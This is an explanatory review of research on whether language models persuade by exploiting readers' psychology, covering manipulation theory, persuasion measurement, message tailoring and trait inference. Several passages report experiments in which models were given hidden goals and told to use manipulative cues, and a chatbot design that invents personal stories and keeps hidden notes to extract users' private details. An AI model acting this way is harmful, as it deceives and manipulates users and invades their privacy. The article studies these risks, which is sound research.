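# Whether AI-generated arguments persuade by exploiting readers' psychology

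## What counts as a psychological lever, and how persuasion is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes text and can hold a conversation. In experiments, after people talk with one about a disputed question, their opinions shift measurably, on average, towards the side it argued for. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the models exploit the individual reader by targeting a personality trait or private fear that makes that person easy to persuade. Others point to biases that nearly everyone shares, such as trust in a confident voice, which a model can exploit without any information about the reader. A third explanation is that the models supply more relevant facts and arguments than most people have ever heard on the subject.

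Each explanation makes a prediction that an experiment can check. If models work on the individual, hiding the reader's age, politics and personality from the model should cost it much of its effect. If they work on shared biases, the loss should come from stripping out the confident tone and the appeals to authority, and if facts do the work, from stripping out the facts. (All three can be partly true, in which case the interesting question is the proportions.)

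### Persuasion, manipulation and levers

Research in this area commonly uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence on what people believe or do that they could in principle resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way and distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts, such as judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind), or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is the special case in which the persuader plants a false belief.

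El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the division is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client about their body. A deeper problem is that philosophers cannot agree on a definition of manipulation that covers the right cases.

One popular proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains that a strict reading of this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising but misses guilt trips, whose targets deliberate throughout. On a looser reading, where any non-rational influence counts, even dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) also finds that the test misses real cases and wrongly includes others. For example, people accept much of what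 others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, but ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation.

Some accounts define manipulation as trickery, and others as pressure. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". That description fits a con artist but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager tricks nobody. The pressure account covers the teenager but not the con artist.

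True statements can also be manipulative. More patients will probably agree to an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate, and a leaflet can mislead through its selection of facts even if each one is accurate. So finding that models persuade mainly with information would not show that they never manipulate.

The term *psychological lever* is narrower and leaves the moral question open. A lever is a feature of how a reader thinks or feels that a message can use to persuade them regardless of how good its reasons are. Levers that work much more on some readers than on others are individual susceptibilities. Suppose a city plans to charge drivers who enter the centre, and a campaign wants to win over a resident who worries constantly about her son's asthma. A message could use that worry without making any claim about the charge: "You know what it is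 like to lie awake listening to him breathe. Next time it could be worse." Other levers are shared biases, which work on most readers. The campaign could write "Every serious transport expert backs the charge. The debate is over" without knowing anything about the resident.

Tailoring means changing a message to suit its reader. Many papers call it personalization, or microtargeting when political campaigns do it. Trait tailoring uses the reader's characteristics, such as age, party, personality or values. A campaign for a congestion charge might tell a resident whose profile marks her as a conservative, "The charge makes drivers pay their own way, instead of sending taxpayers the bill." Reason tailoring responds to what the reader has said. If she had objected that night-shift nurses would have to pay, the campaign might reply, "The charge stops at 7 p.m., so a nurse driving in for the night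 shift pays nothing."

Tailoring a message is different from pulling a psychological lever. The message for conservatives contains a real argument, picked because she would probably care about it, and the reply about nurses answers an objection. The line about experts pulls a lever without any tailoring. So if an experiment finds that tailoring to traits adds little, that counts against the idea that models exploit individual traits, but not against the idea that they exploit biases readers share. It also may not rule out that models exploit individual susceptibility. A chatbot can adjust its approach in real time to what a person types, which El-Sayed and colleagues count among the new risks of persuasion by AI, so it could find the mother's worry without seeing a profile.

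### Two routes to a changed opinion

Much of the research on persuasion by language models draws on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s. They wanted to explain why nearly every variable that researchers had studied raised persuasion in some experiments, lowered it in others and had no effect in the rest. Even an expert source sometimes made a message less persuasive. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argued that a variable's effect depends on how hard people are thinking.

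In the elaboration likelihood model, elaboration means thinking carefully about information that bears on an issue. Readers recall what they already know, check the arguments against it and draw a conclusion. This takes motivation (for example, the issue affects them) and ability (for example, they know something about it and nothing distracts them). Readers follow the central route and weigh the arguments when both are high, but if either is low they follow the peripheral route and rely on cues such as an attractive speaker, an expert's title or the number of arguments. The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and most real cases fall between them.

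The theory predicts that on the central route, strong arguments should persuade, weak ones should fail or even backfire, and the source's status should matter little. On the peripheral route, the source should matter more and the quality of the arguments less. Opinions formed through the central route should also last longer, better resist later counter-persuasion and better predict behaviour. Petty and Cacioppo attribute this to elaboration, which typically integrates the new arguments with a person's other beliefs about the subject. Responding to a cue doesn't require that integration.

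In a classic test, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981, *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*) told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the chancellor was considering policy changes, then played each of them a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Half the students learned that the changes would come the following year, and half that they would come in ten years, long after they had left. The recording gave either eight strong arguments, with statistics and data, or eight weak ones that relied on quotations and anecdotes (a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job). Students also believed that the recording drew on a report either by a high-school class or by a commission under a Princeton professor.

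The table shows each group's average attitude to the exam. Scores are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. Zero is the overall average, and in a bell-shaped spread about two thirds of people score between −1 and 1. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| When the exam would come | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
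| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was close, replacing weak arguments with strong ones moved attitudes by about 1.1 standard deviations, and replacing the schoolchildren with the professor moved them by about 0.1. When it was ten years off, changing the arguments moved attitudes by about 0.3 and changing the source by about 0.7. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam they might have to sit ended up clearly more favourable than students who had heard nothing. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, later found the same pattern with magazine advertisements, where whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens affected readers more when they had little stake in the product.

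The central route corresponds only loosely to rational persuasion, and the peripheral route only loosely to psychological levers. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments by testing a pool of arguments on other people and keeping those that drew mostly favourable thoughts. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* criticizes this common practice because it judges arguments by their popularity instead of by an independent standard. The experiment therefore showed only that involved students respond to arguments that similar people liked. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that a person's initial attitude may bias even careful thought.

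A reader can notice that a case has many arguments without weighing any of them. Petty and colleagues therefore kept the number at eight throughout, whereas the psychologist Shelly Chaiken had earlier compared messages with two and six arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) report in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that, in a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, people who were apparently relying on shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. A language model that gives many facts could therefore persuade readers because they weigh the facts or because they notice how many there are, and a finding that more facts bring more persuasion does not show which.

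### Isolating an effect

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read a message or chat with a model, and then rate it again. The change in a person's rating proves little by itself, because people sometimes shift their answers after thinking more about the question or guessing what the researcher hopes to see. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to the message or chat, or to a control group that goes through the same steps without it. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups nearly alike in age, politics and everything else. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings.

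If the control group does nothing, a difference between the groups could come from the AI's arguments or from spending ten minutes talking to a machine. People in an active control group do something comparable, such as chatting about an unrelated subject or reading a text.

The size of a measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, about a third of the participants flipped through information cards while the rest talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. The study therefore measured the effect of a conversation compared with one-sided reading, which is likely to be smaller than its effect compared with no information at all.

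Suppose an experiment has three groups. The control group ends at 50, people who read a generic message end at 60, and people who read a tailored version end at 60.4. The generic message adds 10 percentage points (pp), and tailoring adds another 0.4 pp. Comparing only the tailored group with the control group would show a difference of 10.4 pp. It would be true that personalized messages change minds, but 96% of that change would have nothing to do with personalization. Measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing the tailored message with the generic one.

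Small differences also take large samples to detect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with about 100 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 pp. An effect of 0.4 pp is 25 times smaller, so detecting it requires 25² times as many people, or about 61,000 per group. Adjusting for each person's earlier rating reduces this number, often by a lot, so that rating is worth collecting. Still, a study of a few hundred people that finds no significant benefit from tailoring does not show that there is none.

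Percentage points only work when studies share a scale, and many use five-point or seven-point answers instead. Researchers then divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the message above is worth 0.4 and the tailoring 0.016. (Cohen's *d* and Hedges' *g* are both versions of this number; *g* includes a correction for small samples.)

Many papers report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes, such as signing a petition. If 20 of 100 people sign in the control group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 of 100 sign after a conversation, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.43 divided by 0.25, or about 1.7. Signatures rose by 10 percentage points, which is a 50% increase, but the odds ratio is easy to misread as a 70% increase.

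A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, but it doesn't establish that either causes the other. This matters for the dispute over how AI-generated arguments persuade, because much of the evidence consists of correlations between features of conversations and how persuasive those conversations were.

Akbulut and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence. They had another language model search the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Participants moved less towards the model's side in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned another group or made people doubt their surroundings. This correlation doesn't establish why appeals to fear went with less persuasion. Frightening people may put them off, or the model may have turned to fear when a participant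 was already resisting, and that resistance would also explain the poor result.

The same study also varied the model's instructions at random. Both versions gave the model a hidden goal, but one told it to use manipulative cues, while the other did not ask for such cues and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue under the first version and 8.8% under the second, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people. This is better evidence about whether the cues persuade people, because a participant's stubbornness could not have influenced which instructions the model got. However, the instructions differed in more than the cues, and the result did not hold for a financial choice, where the manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing leanings more often.

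The best test of a mechanism is to take a persuader that works and remove one ingredient from the messages shown to a randomly chosen group of readers. If messages have an effect of 10 percentage points with facts and 4 without them, removing the facts reduced the effect by 6 points. Because readers were assigned at random, differences between the groups should not explain the drop. But a model told not to cite facts may also write shorter and vaguer messages, so the experimenter has to check for that.

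### How persuasive the early models were

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pools the results of experiments that directly compared how well models and people persuade. Of the 112 papers screened, only seven qualified, giving 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. On average, models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so the data are consistent with a small advantage for either models or people.

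Because the comparison was with human persuaders, a tie could mean that both had a large effect or that both had a tiny one. The result also covers only older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search ended in May 2025. Newer models have since beaten expert humans.

About 76% of the variation between the estimates behind this average went beyond what chance would produce, so the models clearly did better in some settings than in others. No single factor (the model, the subject, or whether the exchange was a conversation or a single message) explained the differences. Together, these factors seemed to account for 82% of them, with conversations more persuasive than single messages. But as Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn, a formula with five adjustable terms will fit 12 data points fairly well whether or not those factors matter. Two of the 12 estimates were based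 on how effective people thought a message was rather than on changes in their opinions, and such ratings can overstate a message's effect.

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier et al., July 2026), by a team that shares two members with the earlier one, used a system of AI agents to repeat the meta-analysis, from the search to the statistics. The system found a larger advantage for the models, 0.14 standard deviations, from 20 estimates in eight studies, with even more variation between them. One of the eight studies should have been excluded because it measured which messages people preferred rather than how persuasive they were. The system's question also allowed comparisons with messages that humans hadn't written. The higher figure is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that models and humans are equally persuasive.

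More important for the question of mechanism, Hölbling and colleagues observe that the studies almost exclusively recorded outcomes, such as a changed attitude or a choice, and seldom measured the psychological processes behind them. They suggest that models may be stronger on the central route and humans on the peripheral one, because the models' messages tended to be more analytical and the humans' more vivid and emotional. That is a guess based on the style of the texts, and an analytical style can itself serve as a peripheral cue. The pooled results also show little about tailoring, because only one of the seven studies tried it.

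## What research on human persuaders found about tailored messages

Health educators, psychologists and advertisers tailored messages long before language models could write a new one for each reader. They wrote a few versions by hand, then used a questionnaire, a person's nationality or their online behaviour to decide who got which. Their experiments give some idea of how much a profile of the reader helps a persuader.

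### What the messages matched, and why it should help

In a typical health scheme, a smoker answers questions about how much they smoke, why they want to stop and what makes it hard. A computer then picks paragraphs from a library and prints a leaflet. The leaflet includes a paragraph about weight for someone who fears gaining it, and leaves out advice about relapse for someone who has never tried to stop. It should work better because it wastes less of the reader's time and deals with the obstacles they face. Much of this is reason tailoring, since the leaflet addresses what the person wrote, though many schemes also use traits such as age and gender.

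Most health tailoring assumes that people want roughly the same things but differ in what they believe. A reader who doubts that sunscreen matters for health gets evidence that it does. This approach overlooks readers who don't much care about their health but do care about how their skin looks. Matching to motives means tailoring a message to what the reader wants. The idea goes back to psychologists of the 1950s, who argued that an attitude serves some purpose for the person who holds it, and that a message has to address that purpose to change the attitude. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress the chance to meet people to someone who wants company, and the benefits to society to someone with altruistic goals.

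Personality is a broader target for tailoring. In *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for the same mobile phone, one for each of the five traits psychologists most often use to describe personality (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). The advertisement for extraverts focused on excitement, for instance, and the one for anxious people focused on safety. The 324 survey participants rated an advertisement more highly the better it fitted their personality. The study popularized the idea of matching messages to personality, although people's opinions of an advertisement are weak evidence of what they will buy.

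Moral reframing matches an argument to the reader's moral values. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that American environmental messages are mostly about harm and care, which liberals tend to see as moral issues more than conservatives do. A message they wrote about contamination and purity largely eliminated the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. Telling conservatives that a congestion charge makes drivers pay their own way is another example of moral reframing.

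Of these techniques, matching a message to the reader's personality comes closest to exploiting their psychology. The phone is no more exciting for an extravert than for anyone else, and a familiar tone may make a reader trust the message without giving them better reasons to.

Matching a message to its reader can also make the reader think harder about it. In *Self-Schema Matching and Attitude Change*, Wheeler, Petty and Bizer (2005) varied whether an advertisement's wording suited the reader's personality and whether its arguments were strong or weak. The strength of the arguments mattered more when the wording suited the reader. This suggests that matching leads readers to weigh the arguments carefully, which psychologists call the central route to persuasion, so a persuader with weak arguments would do better with a generic message.

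### How large the gains were

Meta-analyses usually report a correlation between getting the matched message and changing in the intended direction. *Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) found a correlation of .074 for tailored health leaflets, across 57 studies with 58,454 participants. That is a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations, or just under 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The gain varied with factors including the health behaviour, the length of the follow-up and what the comparison group received. Even a gain this small can be worthwhile when a health service sends out millions of leaflets. Later meta-analyses of messages matched to health beliefs or demographics also mostly found correlations below .10.

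Matching messages to people's motives did better. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants, published up to the end of 2018. The messages promoted products, health behaviors and causes as varied as granola bars, cancer screening and political candidates. The average correlation between matching and persuasion was .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22), or about 0.4 standard deviations. This is the gain over another persuasive message, so the effect compared with no message could be larger.

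That average is a poor guide to what a persuader would gain from a profile, partly because many of the 702 experiments did not match messages to readers' own traits. Some matched the message to the product, as when an advertisement for chocolate stresses taste and one for yogurt stresses nutrition. Others first created a motive, for example by getting people to think about independence, and then gave them a message that suited it. A persuader with a profile has to measure readers' motives or infer them. The correlation was .17 when experimenters measured the motive and .14 when they inferred it from something like nationality, compared with .22 when they created it.

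The results were also very uneven. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues calculated the range in which a new experiment's result would probably fall, and for most outcomes it ran from −.20 or lower to above .50. They expect about one effect in ten to be −.20 or worse, meaning that the matched message clearly loses. Gains were larger for consumer products than for health, and for short messages than for long ones. Among patients and people at risk of an illness, the average fell below .10. (About 64% of the studies recruited students.)

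Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers to abandon negative ones, is another concern. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found no overall difference between published articles and unpublished theses, and little sign of bias in direct comparisons between two messages. But in tests for a crossover, in which each of two groups prefers the message meant for it, suspiciously many results were just barely statistically significant. A comparison with theses also can't detect studies that nobody wrote up. The average experiment had about 294 participants, but reliably detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations takes about 1,400, so studies could easily have missed small gains and gone unpublished.

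The size of the average effect is another reason not to apply it to politics. A correlation of .17 amounts to nearly 9 points on the 0 to 100 scale from the match alone, whereas *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found that the whole effect of AI-written political messages was mostly 2.5 to 4 points. People have usually heard more about immigration than about a new phone, and are more attached to their opinion of it.

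### What the matched message has to beat

The measured gain depends heavily on the message the comparison group reads. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues sorted their experiments by the type of comparison message. The right-hand column of the table shows their correlations converted into standard deviations.

| What the matched message competed with | Correlation | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
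| A message that conflicts with the reader's motives | .30 | 0.63 |
| A mismatched message, not classified further | .28 | 0.58 |
| A message neutral towards those motives | .19 | 0.39 |
| A generic message, the same for everyone | .17 | 0.35 |

Matched messages looked almost twice as effective when compared with conflicting messages as when compared with generic ones. This compares different experiments, which may also differ in other ways, and Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder later tested the point directly in two experiments with American adults, reported in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (2025). An appeal to the other side's political values, such as a conservative appeal shown to liberals, reduced persuasion more than an appeal to people's own side's values increased it. Much of tailoring's apparent benefit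 may therefore come from avoiding conflicting messages, which a sensible generic message does without any data about the reader.

Suppose a campaign has two messages, and the public consists of two groups of equal size. Message A moves the first group by 6 percentage points and the second by 4, and message B does the reverse. If the campaign sends everyone the same message, whichever it is, it gains 5 points on average. If it sends each group the message that suits it, it gains 6.

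An experimenter who compares matched readers with mismatched ones will find effects of 6 points and 4 points, and can truthfully report that matching makes a message 50% more persuasive. But matching raises the campaign's result from 5 points to 6, a gain of 20%, because without matching, only some readers would have received the wrong message.

The campaign will also misjudge some people. If it identifies the right group 70% of the time, the average effect is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 points, so the gain from tailoring shrinks to 0.4 points, or 8%. At 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, the gain is zero. If a third message, C, moves both groups by 5.5 points, sending C to everybody works better than tailoring A and B at 70% accuracy. Tailoring would beat C only if the campaign were right more than 75% of the time.

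Tailoring messages to different groups may not help, even when some groups are much easier to persuade than others. If message A moves two groups by 8 and 4 points and message B moves them by 6 and 3, the first group is twice as easy to persuade, but A is the better message for both. A campaign can use a profile to decide whom to spend its money on, but the profile can improve its choice of message only if different groups have different best messages.

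### The Facebook experiments

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known test of personality matching outside the laboratory, three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target users by personality, so the researchers used page likes as a proxy. An earlier Facebook app had collected personality-test scores and page likes from millions of users, and the researchers used these data to find pages whose fans were unusually extraverted or introverted. People who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts, and fans of the science-fiction series "Stargate" tended to be introverts. Facebook then showed the advertisements to users associated with at least one such page.

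The first campaign was for a British beauty retailer and reached about 3.1 million women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five lively advertisements for extraverts and five quiet ones for introverts, and each audience received both kinds. The second campaign was for a crossword app and used a different trait, openness to experience, which separates people who like novelty from those who prefer convention. The table gives each audience's response per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

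| Audience and outcome | Matching advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, beauty purchases | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts, beauty purchases | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness, app installs | 956 | 415 |
| High openness, app installs | 478 | 537 |

Across the two audiences for beauty products, women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one. Matching led to roughly 5 extra purchases per 100,000 women but did not change how many clicked. People shown a matching advertisement for the crossword app were 1.31 times as likely to install it, but the benefit came from people low in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched version, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

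Both ratios compare matching with mismatching, so the arithmetic of messages A and B applies. If the beauty retailer's two audiences were the same size, showing everyone the quiet advertisements would have produced about 13.6 sales per 100,000, against 15.1 with matching. On these figures, the gain from knowing a woman's personality was 11% rather than 54%. For the crossword app, matching had no advantage over showing everyone the advertisement for conventional people, which had the higher install rate in both audiences.

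The third campaign compared a tailored advertisement with a company's standard one, which is closer to the choice a real advertiser faces. The product was a puzzle game whose likely players were fairly introverted. The standard text advertised "intense action", while the tailored text began "Phew! Hard day?" and offered a puzzle to wind down with. Installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the gentler text may simply have worked better for everyone. Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that this does not fully explain the increase.

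They also reasonably argue that their figures understate what is possible, since they inferred each person's personality from a single "like". In the app's data, fans of the extraverted pages averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, and fans of the introverted pages averaged 0.20 below it. If scores within each audience follow a bell curve with the same spread as scores overall, only about 64% of people would fall on the expected side of the midpoint between the two averages. Better profiles would reduce these errors, but they would not help where one advertisement is best for everybody, as with the crossword app.

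### Whether the experiments measured persuasion at all

All these calculations assume that the people who saw the different advertisements were otherwise alike. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design did not ensure this. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences and the advertisements, but Facebook's software determined which members of each audience saw each advertisement.

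Advertising platforms hold an auction whenever there is space for an advertisement on someone's screen. The platform considers both the advertisers' bids and its own prediction of how that person will respond, so two advertisements with the same official audience can reach different kinds of people within it.

A hypothetical example shows how differences in who sees each advertisement could look like persuasion. Suppose each of the two beauty audiences contains keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000 whichever advertisement they see, and reluctant ones, who buy at a rate of 5. Suppose also that Facebook delivers matching advertisements to a group that is two thirds keen shoppers, and mismatched ones to a group that is one third keen shoppers. The matching advertisements will produce 15 sales per 100,000 and the mismatched ones 10, almost exactly the gap that Matz and colleagues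 observed, even though matching has no effect on whether any woman in the example buys.

In *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), the original team agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but considered it highly unlikely that this explained their own results. The pattern of sales rules out some simple versions of the objection. If Facebook had merely found better customers for the quiet advertisements, or for the introverted audience, both matched and mismatched sales would have risen. Its software could have created a false benefit from matching only by finding better customers specifically when the advertisement suited the audience.

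Such software is designed to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, so the advertisements being compared can reach different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, documented this problem, known as divergent delivery, in their own online experiment. They explain that even when a platform's testing tool randomly decides which users are eligible for each advertisement, the targeting algorithm still selects among those users, and the advertiser can't switch it off. The resulting bias can change the size of a measured difference and even reverse its direction. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender, but the platform selects users based on many other factors that it doesn't disclose to advertisers.

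The Facebook experiments show that advertisements can sell more when paired with certain audiences on a platform that optimizes delivery. This is useful to advertisers, who don't care whether the extra sales come from the wording or the delivery algorithm. But it is much weaker evidence that matching a message to someone's personality changes their mind.

Survey experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides what each participant sees. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) matched real political advertisements from Facebook to participants' openness. Participants found the matched advertisements more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned them about the targeting. However, finding an advertisement persuasive is not the same as changing an opinion or a vote.

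Public fear of psychological targeting comes more from the Cambridge Analytica scandal than from any of these experiments. The British consultancy, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality-quiz app, mostly without their knowledge. It boasted that it could target voters by personality. Britain's data-protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly well known and used commonly available technology. No published experiment has established that its advertisements changed votes.

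### Political messages move different groups by similar amounts

Political scientists have also studied tailoring by asking whether groups respond differently to the same message. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock analysed a large collection of survey experiments in which people read information or arguments about policy. Republicans and Democrats began far apart, and after reading the same message both moved towards its side by about the same amount. Coppock calls this movement parallel because the gap between the groups stayed about as wide as before. He found the same pattern across other divisions, such as age and education.

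Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 campaign advertisements from the 2016 presidential election in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The advertisements had small average effects on how people saw the candidates and intended to vote, and the effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The researchers found no sign that the averages were small because advertisements worked strongly on some people and backfired on others.

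If each message moved every group equally, tailoring would be pointless, because the same message would be best for everyone. But "about the same amount" leaves room for modest differences, which are hard to detect. Suppose message A has an effect of 6 points in one group and 4 in the other. An experiment needs 25 times as many participants to detect that 2-point difference as reliably as the 5-point average effect. The difference is 2.5 times smaller than the average, and its margin of error in the same sample is twice as wide, so the experiment must be 5 times as precise, which takes 25 times the sample. Comparing Democrats with Republicans also can't rule out that a person is susceptible for reasons that have little to do with party, such as a parent's fear about a child's asthma.

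In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) therefore measured directly how much tailoring adds to a message's persuasiveness. They showed a set of policy advertisements to one sample of Americans and used machine learning, rather than a theory about which message suits whom, to predict from people's characteristics which advertisement would persuade each kind of person most. They then randomly assigned new participants to see the advertisement predicted to suit them, the one that had done best overall, or one picked at random.

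When all the advertisements aimed to change the same policy attitude, the targeted choice was on average at least 70% more persuasive than either alternative. This is the strongest result in favour of tailoring from the political experiments, and much larger than the 20% gain from perfect matching in the example of A and B. The absolute gain is still small because the advertisements have small effects to begin with. If the best single advertisement moves people by 2 points, 70% more adds 1.4 points. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested, and it was more limited when the researchers used targeting to decide which policy to talk to people about.

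Tailoring messages to more than one characteristic brought no detectable further gain. This is evidence against the idea that a persuader needs a detailed psychological profile of each voter. Most of the available benefit seems to come from testing many messages on real people and knowing one relevant fact about the recipient. Replacing that testing with a language model's predictions of what would suit a reader may lose the benefit, since Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for GPT-4's targeted messages over its best untargeted one.

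## The case that models exploit the individual reader's traits

Tailoring a message means finding out what the reader is like and writing something that suits them. Computers took over much of the first task years ago. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) lists studies in which algorithms estimated people's traits from their Facebook likes, profile pictures, card spending and smartphone sensors. The writing stayed slow and expensive until language models could produce a new version in seconds. A chatbot can also ask the reader questions. Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that earlier microtargeting involved no dialogue, so the persuader could not do this.

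Those who think that models exploit the individual reader argue that a model can learn what a particular reader is like and write text that fits, and that such text persuades more than text that doesn't fit. They expect this combination to be powerful. For example, a chatbot could discover the mother's worry about her son's asthma in ten minutes of small talk, then use it to argue for the congestion charge. No database lists that worry, so experiments with questionnaires and page likes may be a poor guide to how well this would work.

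The case depends on all three steps. A model that can accurately infer readers' traits is a threat to privacy, but that ability makes it more persuasive only if tailoring its text to those traits works better than not tailoring it.

### What a model can learn about a reader

*Beyond Memorization* (2023) reports that language models could infer Reddit users' location, sex, income and other personal details from their comments, and that the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, GPT-4 identified Melbourne from a comment about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre the city is known for.

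The same researchers also wrote instructions for a chatbot to draw out such details. The instructions tell the model to make up a personal experience related to the user's topic, then ask a casual follow-up question whose answer would narrow down the user's age, sex or location. Before each reply, the model writes a note, hidden from the user, on what the user has revealed so far and what the next answer is likely to reveal. The researchers tested this chatbot only on simulated users.

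Real people also reveal more personal information when a chatbot is designed to elicit it. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that they revealed up to 12.5 times more, based on the 502-participant experiment in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025). The most effective chatbots took a social approach, offering sympathy and stories of their own, and people saw little risk in talking to them.

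The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this kind of inference with a guessing game, in which people and 35 models tried to uncover a hidden personal fact across 5,060 conversations. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarizes the two years of Institute research that included the game, with more than 80,000 participants, and lists models' ability to make inferences about people among the main results. But the players knew there was a fact to find, whereas a persuader doesn't know whether a reader has a useful weakness, or what kind, and has to use part of a short conversation to find out.

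A persuader can know that a reader is 43 and lives in Leeds without knowing which arguments the reader is susceptible to. Knowing the reader's personality might reveal this, but personality usually takes more evidence to judge. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a finding that software with 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did. A few minutes of chat about a charity or a tax provides much less evidence.

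Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for signs of a speaker's personality in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability, such as the probability that a speaker is highly extraverted. The researchers set the weights using about 100 invented conversations for each category. They then applied the probes to real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, and compared the scores with the personality ratings that came with the conversations.

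The probes did slightly better on extraversion than simply asking the probed model or a version of GPT-4.1, but worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Jaipersaud and colleagues concede that one of the conversations they print seems to offer no clue to whether the potential donor is an introvert.

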